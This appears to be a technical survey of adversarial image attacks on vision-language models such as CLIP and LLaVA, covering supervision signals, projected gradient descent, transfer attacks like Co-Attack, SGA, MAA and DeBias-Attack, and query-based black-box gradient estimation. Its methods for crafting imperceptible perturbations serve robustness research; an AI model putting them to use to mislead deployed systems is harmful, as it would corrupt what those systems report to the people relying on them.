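# Adversarial attacks on vision-language models and the choice of supervision signal

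## How an image attack on a vision-language model is built

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text together. Some of these models score how well a picture and a sentence match, while others write text about the picture. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small, deliberate change to the image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes the model score or describe it incorrectly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) altered a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair so that the captioning model BLIP-2 would describe it as a hand-drawn sketch of a Porsche 911. BLIP-2 called it a pencil drawing of a sports car. A wrong caption does little harm by itself, but they were concerned about systems that run code or control robots based on such a model's interpretation of an image.

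Researchers had been fooling image classifiers in this way for years before vision-language models became common. The obvious way to attack a classifier is to raise the loss on the correct label until the classifier errs. With a vision-language model, the attacker must choose one of several quantities to optimize, some at the model's output and some deep inside it. The chosen quantity is the supervision signal. It determines how much the attacker must know about the model and what data the attack needs, and it has a considerable effect on whether an image perturbed for one question still misleads the model on the next.

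### From pixels to tokens

Most of these models begin with a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design for image classification. The transformer cuts an image of H × W pixels into squares of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also places an extra learned vector, the class token or [CLS], at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no part of the image.

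The whole sequence then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes a weighted sum of the other vectors into each vector, so the class token gradually collects information from the patches, and the patches collect it from one another. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the final state of the class token to represent the whole image and attached their classifier to it. The network also outputs the other final states, called patch tokens, which their classifier did not use.

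The most common encoder in this literature takes images of 336 × 336 pixels and cuts them into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patch tokens. Each patch token is a list of 1,024 numbers, as is the single class token. An attacker can try to disturb either the patch tokens, which contain about 590,000 numbers in total, or the class token.

### CLIP: one image vector against one text vector

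That encoder comes from OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has a vision encoder and a text encoder. A linear map after each gives their outputs the same number of dimensions, so images and sentences become points in one shared space.

The training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. Take a batch of N pairs. The two encoders turn them into N image vectors and N text vectors, and the cosine of the angle between each image vector and each text vector fills an N × N table of similarities. Only N of the entries belong to real pairs. Training raises those and lowers the other N² − N. For image i the loss is

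−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and text j, and τ is a learned temperature that sets how sharply small differences in similarity count. A mirror-image term does the same for each text against all the images, and the total is the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image vector had to lie closer to its own caption than to 32,767 others. They had first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption. That proved slow, and when they swapped word prediction for the contrastive objective in a simple baseline, its learning became about four times as efficient.

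After training, CLIP can classify images without further examples. The user embeds the candidate class names and the image, then picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the image vector. Retrieval uses the same comparison to rank captions by similarity to an image, or images by similarity to a caption. In versions of CLIP with a vision transformer, the image vector is the class token after a linear map, and the patch tokens are not used directly.

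The shared space is convenient for an attacker because it reduces the similarity between an image and a sentence to a single number, which has a gradient with respect to every pixel.

### LLaVA: patch tokens into a language model

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which keeps CLIP's vision encoder but replaces its text encoder with a full language model, Vicuna. A projector connects the two by converting each patch token into a vector of the size that the language model uses for words. In the first version, the projector was a single matrix W. LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and moved to the 336-pixel encoder.

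*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) traces the path of an image through LLaVA. The software crops the image to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. The encoder returns 576 vectors. The projector widens each of them, from 1,024 numbers to 5,120 in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The user's question becomes a sequence of vectors too, the software joins the two sequences end to end, and the language model writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

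p(y | image, question) = Πᵢ p(yᵢ | earlier answer tokens, image, question)

Captioning and question answering both run through this one path. They differ only in the text that accompanies the image.

Most current large vision-language models still have the same three parts in the same order, according to *LRCP* (2026). *ReVA* (2026) describes a recent example, built on the language model Qwen, that passes a 24 × 24 grid of patch tokens through a two-layer projector and discards the class token. Projectors have also stayed simple. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) objects that most of them are a plain linear layer over fixed patch features, which leaves the language model to separate the mixed meanings in each patch. Such a projector therefore does little to correct an attacker's changes to a patch token.

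Liu and colleagues kept CLIP's weights frozen throughout LLaVA's training. They trained the projector on captions, then the projector and the language model together on conversations. Anyone who downloads CLIP therefore has an exact copy of LLaVA's vision encoder. Each layer of the encoder produces its own patch tokens, so an attacker who wants to disturb what the language model receives has to know which layer supplies it. The choice of layer also had a small effect on accuracy: on a set of science questions, Liu and colleagues got 90.92% with features taken before the last layer and 89.96% with features from the last layer. They guessed that the last layer leans towards global properties of the image and the one before it keeps more local detail.

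Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested how much the class token and the patch tokens differ in the information they hold, using pairs of photographs that differ only in whether one object is to the left or the right of another. A model scores on a pair only if it matches both photographs to the right captions, so guessing gives 25%, and a model that prefers the same caption for both photographs scores zero on that pair. On one set of these pairs, CLIP scored 1.9%, while LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen encoder, scored 93.2%.

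That comparison changes the language model along with the tokens, so Li and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA whose language model received only the class token. It scored 8.7%, while a version trained the same way with patch tokens scored 68.9%. To test whether CLIP only lacked suitable training data, they fine-tuned it on LLaVA's training data with captions in which "left" and "right" were swapped, but it still scored below chance. The patch tokens contain the spatial detail, and the class token does not carry it in a form that either design can use.

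Classification and retrieval with CLIP depend on the class token, while captioning and question answering with a LLaVA-type model depend on the patch tokens. A perturbation can change one kind of token a lot and the other only a little, which is why attacks on the class token later turned out to be weaker against models that generate text.

### The attack as a constrained search

Write x for the clean image and δ for the perturbation. The attacker looks for

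max L(x + δ)  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where L is the supervision signal and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. An ordinary image file stores each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 allows each value to move by at most four levels in either direction. An attacker who wants a quantity to fall rather than rise puts a minus sign in front of it and uses the same formula.

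The usual method for this search is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

The word "descent" is used because climbing L is the same as descending −L. In each round, the attacker runs the current image through the model, computes L, and works backwards through the network to get the gradient ∇L, which gives the direction of change that would increase L for each colour value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient, so every value moves by the same small step α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. The attacker also keeps every value between 0 and 255 so that the result is a valid image.

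Here is one colour value over seven rounds, with a budget of 4/255 and a step of 1/255. It starts at 120, so it can take any value from 116 to 124.

| Round | Value before | Sign of gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | + | 121 | 121 |
| 2 | 121 | + | 122 | 122 |
| 3 | 122 | − | 121 | 121 |
| 4 | 121 | + | 122 | 122 |
| 5 | 122 | + | 123 | 123 |
| 6 | 123 | + | 124 | 124 |
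| 7 | 124 | + | 125 | 124 |

The gradient changes sign in round 3 because the other values in the image have also changed by then. A 336×336 colour image has 338,688 values, and each round updates all of them at once. In round 7 the projection undoes the step, and the value will stay at 124 until its gradient turns negative. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of length ε, so it would move this value straight to 124 using only the first gradient.

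The search can start from the clean image or from a random point within the budget. The clean image is a bad starting point for some signals. For example, an attacker may want to lower the similarity between the embeddings of the perturbed and clean images. At δ = 0 the embeddings are identical, so their similarity is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is zero. Adding a little random noise moves the search away from this point.

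To test the method, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They used small classifiers of handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, and their signal was the loss on the correct label, so the conjecture does not automatically extend to a language model with billions of parameters. If something like it holds there, improving the optimiser will help an attacker little, and the choice of L will matter more. Mądry and colleagues also used the search to train classifiers on the worst perturbations it could find. A similar procedure produces robust encoders, which are a defence against these attacks.

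### The signals and what each one needs

The table lists the main candidates for L. "Embedding" means the vector that a CLIP-type encoder produces for a whole image or text.

| Supervision signal | What the attacker does with it | Model access | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth label | Raises the loss on the correct class | Gradients through the whole classifier | The correct label of each image |
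| Answer tokens | Lowers the probability of the correct answer, or raises that of a chosen one | Gradients through vision encoder, projector and language model | A question or prompt, and an answer to it |
| Target text embedding | Raises the image's similarity to a chosen sentence | A vision encoder and its matching text encoder | The target sentence |
| Target image embedding | Raises the image's similarity to a chosen picture | A vision encoder | The target picture, real or generated |
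| Class token | Lowers similarity to the clean image's class token | A vision encoder | The clean image only |
| Patch tokens | Lowers similarity to the clean image's patch tokens | A vision encoder | The clean image only |
| Intermediate features | Moves the vectors at some inner layer, away from the clean ones or towards a target's | The model up to that layer | The clean image, and a target if there is one |

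The loss in the answer-token row is the closest to the attacker's ultimate goal because it measures the model's output. For the correct answer y, the attacker raises the output loss −log p(y | x + δ, question). This takes considerable compute, since every step needs a forward and backward pass through the entire language model. The loss also depends on a particular question and answer, so a different question is, strictly speaking, a different problem for the attacker to solve.

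The attacks in the rows that use only a vision encoder avoid this drawback. They need no question or answer, and one perturbation can serve for every task. However, they guarantee nothing about the output. Lowering the similarity between two sets of patch tokens is only a proxy for causing a wrong answer, and the language model might still produce the right one. Much of the research since 2022 tests how well such proxies work.

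Some of the entries overlap. A picture of the target can come from a text-to-image generator, and Zhao and colleagues, who made theirs this way, needed only the generator's output, not access to its internals. In CLIP, a single linear map turns the class token into the image embedding, so the two are nearly the same.

### Access, goals and transfer

An attacker with white-box access knows the architecture and weights of the victim model, the one the perturbed image is meant to mislead, and can therefore compute its gradients. An attacker with black-box access knows none of the internals and may see only the text that a paid service returns. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes grey-box access, in which the attacker knows the vision encoder and nothing after it. This is a fair description of what an outsider knows about many open models, given that LLaVA's developers left a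 public encoder unchanged.

A black-box attacker can't compute the victim model's gradients, so an attacker who wants gradients usually turns to a surrogate, an open model such as CLIP. The attacker runs the whole search on the surrogate, then sends the finished image to the victim. Zhao and colleagues point out that the success of this method depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. They also describe estimating a gradient from the victim's answers by submitting many slightly different copies of an image and comparing the replies.

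An untargeted attack succeeds if the model misreads the image in any way. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces a particular wrong reading, such as the Porsche. Targeted attacks are normally much harder, because almost all changes to an image's representation move it somewhere other than the chosen target. These terms describe the attacker's aim, and the same signal can often serve both aims if the attacker reverses its sign and uses a different reference vector.

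An attack transfers when the perturbed image succeeds in a setting it was not optimised for. There are at least three kinds of transfer, which later results treat separately: to another model, to another question put to the same model, and to another task, such as from captioning to question answering. In the second kind, for example, an attacker might optimise the image against "What is in this picture?" and the user might ask about the colour of the car. An attack can do well on one kind and badly on another, so a claim that it "transfers" means little unless it specifies which kind.

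### How studies score an attack

In retrieval, the model ranks a set of captions for an image, and the match counts as correct if the true caption is among the first k, often with k = 1. The attack succeeds if the perturbation pushes the true caption out of the first k. The success rate depends on whether a study counts all pairs or only those the model matched correctly before the attack.

Captions need a more elaborate score, because many different sentences can describe a picture correctly. The standard one, CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), compares the model's caption with several that people wrote for the same image. It first reduces words to their stems, so "fishing" and "fished" both become "fish". It then lists all phrases of one to four words and weights each by how often it occurs in the caption and how rare it is across the dataset. The rarity factor is the logarithm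 of the total number of images divided by the number whose human captions contain the phrase, so a phrase that occurs for every image has a weight of log 1 = 0. For each phrase length, the weights form a vector, and CIDEr averages the cosine similarity between the model's vector and each human one. The score is the mean of these averages over the four lengths. Studies often use CIDEr-D, the variant that *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adopted for its evaluation server. It adds clipping and a length penalty to prevent captions that exploit the formula from getting inflated scores. The usual software also scales the result, and a good captioning model can score above 100.

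CIDEr suits untargeted attacks. Mei and colleagues report the relative drop in score, so a fall from 100 to 20 would count as 80% degradation. However, a fluent caption of the wrong scene and gibberish can both score low, and the score doesn't show whether a targeted attack reached its target.

*VQA* (2015) introduced an accuracy measure for question answering. Ten people answer each question, and the model's answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer, so three matches earn full marks. This is a sensible way to allow for human disagreement, but it makes the measure less sensitive to attacks. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a review of the field, found that both "yes" and "no" would earn full marks on more than 13% of the yes/no questions in one large dataset. An attack that flips the model's answer to such a question leaves its score unchanged.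 The review also notes that a system that answers "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71% on them. An attack could therefore stop the model from using the image at all, make it always answer "yes", and still leave it scoring 71% on these questions. The meaningful measure of an attack is how far the score falls towards a baseline like this, which is well above zero.

To score a targeted attack, Zhao and colleagues pass the victim's answer and the target sentence through CLIP's text encoder and measure the similarity of the two vectors, averaged over several versions of the encoder. This score gives partial credit to answers that come near the target without reproducing it. It has no natural zero, so the baseline is the score of the victim's answers to clean images. Earlier research that Li and colleagues cite suggests that CLIP's text encoder misses changes in word order, negation and spatial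 relations, so an answer with the right nouns in the wrong arrangement can score well.

More recent studies tend to use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. The judge receives the victim's answer along with the target, or a description of the true image, and decides whether they agree. The attack success rate is the share of perturbed images that pass. This method is more flexible than counting shared phrases, but the judge can be wrong. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade LLaVA's ordinary answers on a scale from 1 to 10. They graded the same answers three times and got nearly the same result each time, an average of 66.7 with a spread of 0.3 when expressed relative to GPT-4's own answers. This shows that the grades were consistent, but they could still have been inaccurate. Li and colleagues decided against using GPT-4 as a judge for their comparison because its verdicts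 can be incorrect and vary with the wording of the prompt. They instead measured the probability that each model gave to the word "Yes". Because an attack success rate depends on the judge, its prompt and the pass mark, two papers could report 60% and 80% for equally strong attacks if one judge was more lenient.

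## 2022–2023: embeddings replace labels in attacks on retrieval models

Attacks on image classifiers raise the loss on the correct class, which requires a fixed list of classes and a probability for each. Image-text retrieval provides neither. The model ranks whatever captions are in the gallery, so the correct answer for an image is a caption rather than a class, and there may be several correct captions. In Flickr30K, a set of 31,783 photographs that most of these studies use, every photograph has five captions.

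Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, took their signal from inside the model instead. For a classifier C, the fast gradient sign method changes the image by

δ = ε · sign( ∇Loss(C(x), y) )

where y is the correct label. They replaced the classifier with the image encoder E, and the label with the encoder's own output for the clean image. The attacker then looks for

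max KL( E(x + δ), E(x) )  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions p and q it equals Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when the two are identical. An embedding is not a probability distribution, so it first has to go through a function such as softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1.

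### Fused and aligned models

Zhang and his co-authors divided the retrieval models of the time into two kinds. Aligned models, such as CLIP, rank captions using only separate image and text encoders. Fused models, such as ALBEF and TCL, also have a multimodal encoder that combines their outputs into one joint embedding. To retrieve a caption, ALBEF first makes a shortlist by comparing the separate embeddings, much as CLIP does, then runs each shortlisted image-caption pair through the multimodal encoder to get the final ranking.

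An attacker can therefore target either of two embeddings in a fused model: the unimodal embedding, which comes from the image or text encoder alone, or the multimodal embedding. Each is a sequence of vectors that starts with a class token. The attacker can measure the divergence on the class token alone or on the whole sequence, which Zhang and colleagues call the full embedding. For the image encoder, the full embedding consists of the class token and all the patch tokens.

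### Which embedding, and which part of it

They also varied whether the attacker changed the image, the text or both, which made twelve combinations. Image attacks used ten steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Text attacks could replace one word using BERT-Attack, which draws plausible substitutes from the language model BERT and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. The table shows how often, in per cent, each attack stopped ALBEF from ranking a correct caption first for a Flickr30K photograph.

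| What the attacker changes | Unimodal, class token | Unimodal, full | Multimodal, class token | Multimodal, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10.1 | 7.3 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Image | 48.7 | 59.2 | 20.5 | 60.0 |
| Both | 64.8 | 66.4 | 35.9 | 65.7 |

Perturbing both the image and the text was more effective than perturbing either alone, though the image perturbation accounted for most of the effect. For image perturbations, the full embedding was a better signal than the class token, by 59.2% to 48.7% in the unimodal case and by 60.0% to 20.5% in the multimodal case. For text perturbations, the unimodal class token was better, at 10.1% compared with 7.3% for the full embedding.

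Zhang and colleagues suggested that the class token of a text encoder carries the meaning of the whole sentence, so disturbing it has a large effect. They thought the class token of an image encoder matters less. They cited an earlier finding that replacing a vision transformer's class token with the average of its other outputs has a negligible effect on accuracy and robustness.

Whether it was better to attack the unimodal or the multimodal embeddings depended on the task. ALBEF uses both for retrieval, and attacks on the two full embeddings did about equally well. In visual entailment, ALBEF uses the multimodal class token to decide whether a sentence follows from a picture, contradicts it or does neither. When both the image and the text were perturbed, attacks on the multimodal embedding succeeded 50.9% of the time using the class token and 52.7% using the full embedding, compared with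 39.0% and 39.5% for attacks on the unimodal embeddings.

CLIP has no multimodal embedding, and Zhang and colleagues attacked only its class token, or the single output vector in versions without a vision transformer. On Flickr30K, with a vision transformer as the image encoder, the success rates were 19.6% for attacks on text alone, 56.2% for images alone and 64.0% for both together. With a convolutional network, the rates were 18.5%, 63.3% and 70.5%.

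A year later, *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the retrieval tests with the same budget and number of steps, and added TCL. The next table combines the figures from its supplement with the earlier ones for attacks that change only the image. MSCOCO is a second, larger set of captioned photographs, and visual grounding means finding the region of a picture that a phrase describes.

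| Model and task | Measured by | Unimodal, class token | Unimodal, full | Multimodal, class token | Multimodal, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, retrieval, Flickr30K | Zhang and colleagues | 48.7 | 59.2 | 20.5 | 60.0 |
| ALBEF, retrieval, Flickr30K | Lu and colleagues | 52.5 | 62.5 | 30.8 | 36.0 |
| ALBEF, retrieval, MSCOCO | Zhang and colleagues | 48.6 | 58.4 | 23.5 | 54.3 |
| ALBEF, entailment | Zhang and colleagues | 25.5 | 31.8 | 39.5 | 42.3 |
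| ALBEF, grounding | Zhang and colleagues | 5.3 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| TCL, retrieval, Flickr30K | Lu and colleagues | 77.9 | 45.1 | 37.4 | 52.1 |
| TCL, entailment | Zhang and colleagues | 29.8 | 19.0 | 32.3 | 32.9 |

On ALBEF, the full embedding is the better signal in every row, although the 40-point gap for the multimodal embedding shrinks to about 5 points in the repeat. On TCL, the unimodal class token is much better in both groups' results. TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF and differs only in its training objectives, so how well the class token works as a signal can't be a fixed property of image encoders. The 2022 explanation therefore applies to ALBEF at most. Researchers returned to the question from 2024 onwards, with a proof and direct tests of patch tokens on models that generate text.

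### When two perturbations cancel

The attacks on both inputs in the first table compute the image and word changes separately. In an entailment example from Zhang and colleagues, perturbing the image alone changed ALBEF's answer from entailment to contradiction, but the attack failed when they also made a word replacement chosen independently of the image change.

The reason is geometric. In a fused model, the image change moves the joint embedding by one vector and the word change moves it by another. If the vectors have lengths a and b and the angle between them is β, the total movement has length

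√( a² + b² + 2ab·cos β )

Two movements of length 1 at an angle of 60° combine into a movement of length 1.73. At 150° the combined length is 0.52, so the two changes together move the embedding only about half as far as either would alone. When Zhang and colleagues measured the angle on a set of entailment examples, separate attacks produced angles spread from 0° to 180°. A related problem arises in an aligned model, where the image and caption start close together and still match if both move in the same direction.

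Their solution, Co-Attack, changes the text first, because a search over words has no gradient to follow. It then optimises the image with the altered text x′ₜ already in place. For a fused model with multimodal encoder M, the attacker maximises

KL( M(x′, x′ₜ), M(x, x′ₜ) ) + α · KL( M(x′, x′ₜ), M(x, xₜ) )

where x′ is the perturbed image and xₜ the original text. The first term measures what the image change adds to the word change. The second measures how far the altered pair has moved from the original pair, so it falls when the two changes work against each other. For CLIP, the attacker instead pushes the perturbed image away from both the clean image and the altered caption. The angles for fused models then fell mostly below 90°. The exact weight α made little difference once it was at least 1.

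On Flickr30K, coordination raised the success rate from 65.7% to 70.6% against ALBEF and from 64.0% to 73.8% against CLIP. But on MSCOCO, the rate against ALBEF fell slightly, from 60.5% to 58.8%.

The entailment results show the cancellation more directly. Entailment has three classes, so Zhang and colleagues went back to the classification loss for this comparison. Perturbing the image alone fooled ALBEF 77.3% of the time. Adding an uncoordinated word change reduced this to 70.6%, while Co-Attack, which coordinates the two changes, reached 79.3%. The same three attacks fooled TCL 72.5%, 66.5% and 76.4% of the time. Coordination therefore reversed the loss caused by the word change, but it beat the image-only attack by only 2 to 4 points.

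Embeddings replaced labels in attacks on retrieval models because retrieval had no labels to use. Where a label existed, it remained the stronger signal on the model under attack. In image-only attacks on ALBEF's entailment answers at the same budget, attacks using the label reached 77.3%, while those using the best embedding signal reached 42.3%.

### One caption is too few

All the success rates so far come from white-box attacks. When Lu and colleagues tested the adversarial images and captions on other models, most of the effect disappeared. Co-Attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on ALBEF but only 15.2% on TCL, although the two models share an architecture. Perturbing image and text separately did slightly better on TCL, at 17.6%, so coordinating the two had mainly fitted the attack more closely to ALBEF. When only the image was perturbed, none of the four signals succeeded more than 5.5%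 of the time on TCL. Choosing between the class token and the full embedding changed the success rate on ALBEF by about ten points for the unimodal embedding and five for the multimodal one, but by less than three points on TCL in either case.

Lu and colleagues traced many of these failures to the image's other captions. Suppose the attacker pushes a photograph away from "a man fishes from a pier". Another model arranges images and sentences a little differently, so the perturbed picture may still land close to "an old man sits by the water at dusk". Retrieval then returns a correct caption and the attack fails. Supervision from one caption was no better than none at preventing this. Among the Co-Attack images that matched none of their captions on ALBEF, 50.5% matched one of the other captions on TCL, compared with 46.8% for the attack with separate perturbations, whose image signal uses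 no caption.

The weakness was already visible on ALBEF. Lu and colleagues ranked 5,000 captions by similarity to each perturbed image. Under Co-Attack, the lowest-ranked of an image's own captions fell to around 2,400th, but the highest-ranked was still around 600th. That is low enough to fool ALBEF, though it leaves less margin when the embedding space changes.

Set-level Guidance Attack, or SGA, works against a set of captions in three steps:

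1. The attacker replaces one word in each of about five captions of the image, choosing words that make the caption less similar to the clean image.
2. The attacker makes five copies of the perturbed image at different sizes, from half to one and a half times the original, and searches for the perturbation that lowers the similarity of every copy to every altered caption.
3. The attacker chooses the final word change again, this time to move the caption away from the perturbed image.

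The signal in the second step is

min Σᵢ Σₛ cos( E(resize(x + δ, s)), T(t′ᵢ) )

where E is the image encoder, T the text encoder, t′ᵢ an altered caption and s a scale. The resized copies show the same scene but give the encoder different pixels, so a perturbation that works on all of them depends less on one exact input.

At the same budget of 2/255, SGA had a success rate of 45.4% when transferred from ALBEF to TCL, compared with 15.2% for Co-Attack. In the other direction, the rate rose from 23.2% to 48.9%. The share of failures on TCL that came from other captions fell from 50.5% to 28.9%. However, the extra captions account for only part of the improvement. SGA reached 40.0% on TCL with five scales and one caption, and 34.0% with five captions and one scale. The resized copies therefore mattered more than the extra captions, though both versions did far better than Co-Attack.

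Transfer between fused and aligned models remained poor. From ALBEF to CLIP with a vision transformer, SGA succeeded 33.4% of the time and Co-Attack 23.6%, but replacing one word of the text without changing the image succeeded 29.3% of the time. From CLIP to ALBEF, SGA's success rate was 13.4%, compared with 9.6% for replacing one word. When Lu and colleagues limited SGA to changing the image, its success rate was 21.2% from ALBEF to TCL and 10.9% from ALBEF to CLIP. SGA would have been of little use to an attacker who controls the image but not the user's text, as is common with models that answer questions.

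They also tested the images on other tasks. Images optimised for retrieval on ALBEF lowered the CIDEr score of the captioning model BLIP from 133.3 to 116.0, while Co-Attack lowered it only to 125.5. Even after the larger drop, of 13%, the captions would still count as good. By then, other researchers were optimising images directly for the text that a model would write.

### From close relatives to other families

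Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025), in *MAA*, blamed the surrogate's own features. In their view, each model relies on particular regions and patterns to match images with text, and the attack learns to disturb the surrogate's instead of features that every model depends on. They also measured how much of the reported transfer came from the replaced word. With CLIP as the surrogate and a budget of 4/255, SGA fooled a larger CLIP model 32.1% of the time when it changed both the image and the text, but only 15.6% when it changed the image alone.

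The Meticulous Adversarial Attack (MAA) changes both the input and the supervision signal. It enlarges the perturbed image and slides a crop window across it, sometimes in steps shorter than the side of a patch. A vision transformer cuts every image along the same grid, so these small shifts move the patch boundaries and expose details that the grid had split. The attack lowers the crops' similarity to the clean image at many layers of the encoder, and also their similarity to the caption. Zhang, Bai and Huang expected early layers to help because those layers respond to local detail that different models process in similar ways.

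With CLIP as the surrogate, MAA raised the success rate on the larger CLIP model from SGA's 32.1% to 54.4%, and on TCL from 16.3% to 41.1%. Removing the crops reduced the rate on the larger CLIP model the most, to 25.5%, which is lower than SGA's. Removing the multi-layer signal reduced it to 45.0%, so the extra layers add about nine points, but only in combination with the crops.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, tested what the surrogate model contributes to adversarial perturbations. They optimised perturbations on CLIP for images that show almost nothing, either random noise or the average of all images in the dataset. Photographs with these perturbations added still fooled CLIP. The perturbations had little image content to exploit, so they must have exploited tendencies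 of the model itself, which Yu and colleagues call surrogate-specific bias. They lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL than perturbations optimised on the photographs themselves, but held up better on a CLIP model with a different image encoder.

Their method, DeBias-Attack, tries to subtract this bias during the search. It computes one gradient g for a perturbation optimised on the real image, and a reference gradient r for a perturbation optimised on the nearly empty one. It evaluates both on the real image and corrects g to

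g − β · ( max(g·r, 0) / ‖r‖² ) · r

The fraction measures how much of g points along r, and β sets how much of that part to remove. For example, if g = (3, 4), r = (1, 0) and β = 1, the corrected gradient is (0, 4). When the two gradients oppose each other, the maximum is zero and g is unchanged. The final perturbation follows the sum of the corrected gradient and its own ordinary gradient, so the bias weakens but does not disappear.

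The three groups used different attack budgets, so their headline figures are hard to compare, but all of them ran SGA, which can serve as a reference. The table gives attack success rates (%) for caption retrieval on Flickr30K, with both the image and one word changed. "CLIP" here is a version with a vision transformer.

| Surrogate → victim | SGA at 2/255 (Lu and colleagues) | SGA at 4/255 (Zhang, Bai and Huang) | MAA at 4/255 (Zhang, Bai and Huang) | SGA at 8/255 (Yu and colleagues) | DeBias-Attack at 8/255 (Yu and colleagues) |
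|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 45.4 | 64.2 | 75.9 | 87.4 | 97.7 |
| TCL → ALBEF | 48.9 | 68.8 | 72.8 | 92.7 | 93.4 |
| ALBEF → CLIP | 33.4 | 38.7 | 39.1 | 37.1 | 70.1 |
| CLIP → ALBEF | 13.4 | 14.9 | 31.8 | 22.8 | 61.5 |

Most of the improvement in transfer between ALBEF and TCL comes from a larger budget, which alone raises SGA from 45.4% to 87.4%. From ALBEF to CLIP, the same increase adds less than four points, and MAA barely improves on SGA. DeBias-Attack is the only attack in the table that transfers well between the two families in both directions.

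DeBias-Attack's lead over GLEAM is smaller than its lead over SGA. GLEAM was the strongest earlier attack in most of Yu and colleagues' tests between the two families, reaching 66.9% from ALBEF to CLIP and 51.8% in the other direction. The correction explains only part of DeBias-Attack's improvement, since the attack still reached 56.9% from ALBEF to CLIP with the correction switched off (β = 0). Removing the whole shared component gave 63.9%, less than the 70.1% from removing part of it, so the reference gradient evidently also contains something useful.

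For attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL, the correction lowered the success rate from 93.3% to 91.9%, which makes sense if closely related models share some of the bias. But the 91.9% should match the 97.7% in the main results, which appears to come from the same attack. The gap of nearly six points makes small differences for this pair hard to trust.

The captioning results have a similar problem. Zhang, Bai and Huang report that MAA, with ALBEF as the surrogate, cut BLIP's CIDEr score from 131.4 to 84.0, while SGA cut it only to 129.0. Lu and colleagues had already lowered it to 116.0 using SGA with half the perturbation budget, so the later comparison probably understates SGA. With a budget of 8/255, Yu and colleagues measured 91.2 for SGA and 56.3 for DeBias-Attack. Attacks that use a retrieval signal can evidently damage captions seriously when the budget is large enough.

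Yu and colleagues also sent images optimised on ALBEF to GPT-4o and counted 67.5% as successes. An image counted as a success if the CLIP similarity between it and GPT-4o's description was below the average for clean images. Some clean images also fall below that average, so the 67.5% includes some images that would have counted as successes without the attack.

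## 2023: matching a target text, a target image or the model's own answer

The attacks on retrieval models push an image away from its own captions. An attacker who wants a model to write a particular sentence also needs a target to push the image towards. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues compared three candidates for that target on models that write text. Their attacker could change the image but not the user's question, and could not see inside the victim model.

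### Three objectives

Each attack starts from a target sentence t*, such as the description of the Porsche sketch. As before, E and T are the surrogate's image and text encoders. Their outputs here are unit vectors, so the dot product of two outputs is their cosine similarity.

The most direct objective, MF-it, matches the image to the sentence:

max E(x + δ) · T(t*)

MF-ii first turns the sentence into a picture with a text-to-image generator G, such as Stable Diffusion, and then matches the image to that picture:

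max E(x + δ) · E(G(t*))

With CLIP, this means matching class tokens, a choice revisited in later variants. The generator is useful when a target sentence has no matching photograph. When the target sentences were MSCOCO captions, the real photographs worked about as well as generated images.

MF-tt works on the victim's own words. If V(x, q) is the text that the victim writes about image x in reply to question q, the attacker looks for

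max T( V(x + δ, q) ) · T(t*)

This is the closest of the three to what the attacker wants, but it has no gradient that an outsider can compute. Zhao and colleagues estimated one from queries. Call the quantity above S(x), let r₁ to r_N be random noise patterns, and let σ set their size. Then

∇S(x) ≈ (1/Nσ) Σₙ [ S(x + σrₙ) − S(x) ] · rₙ

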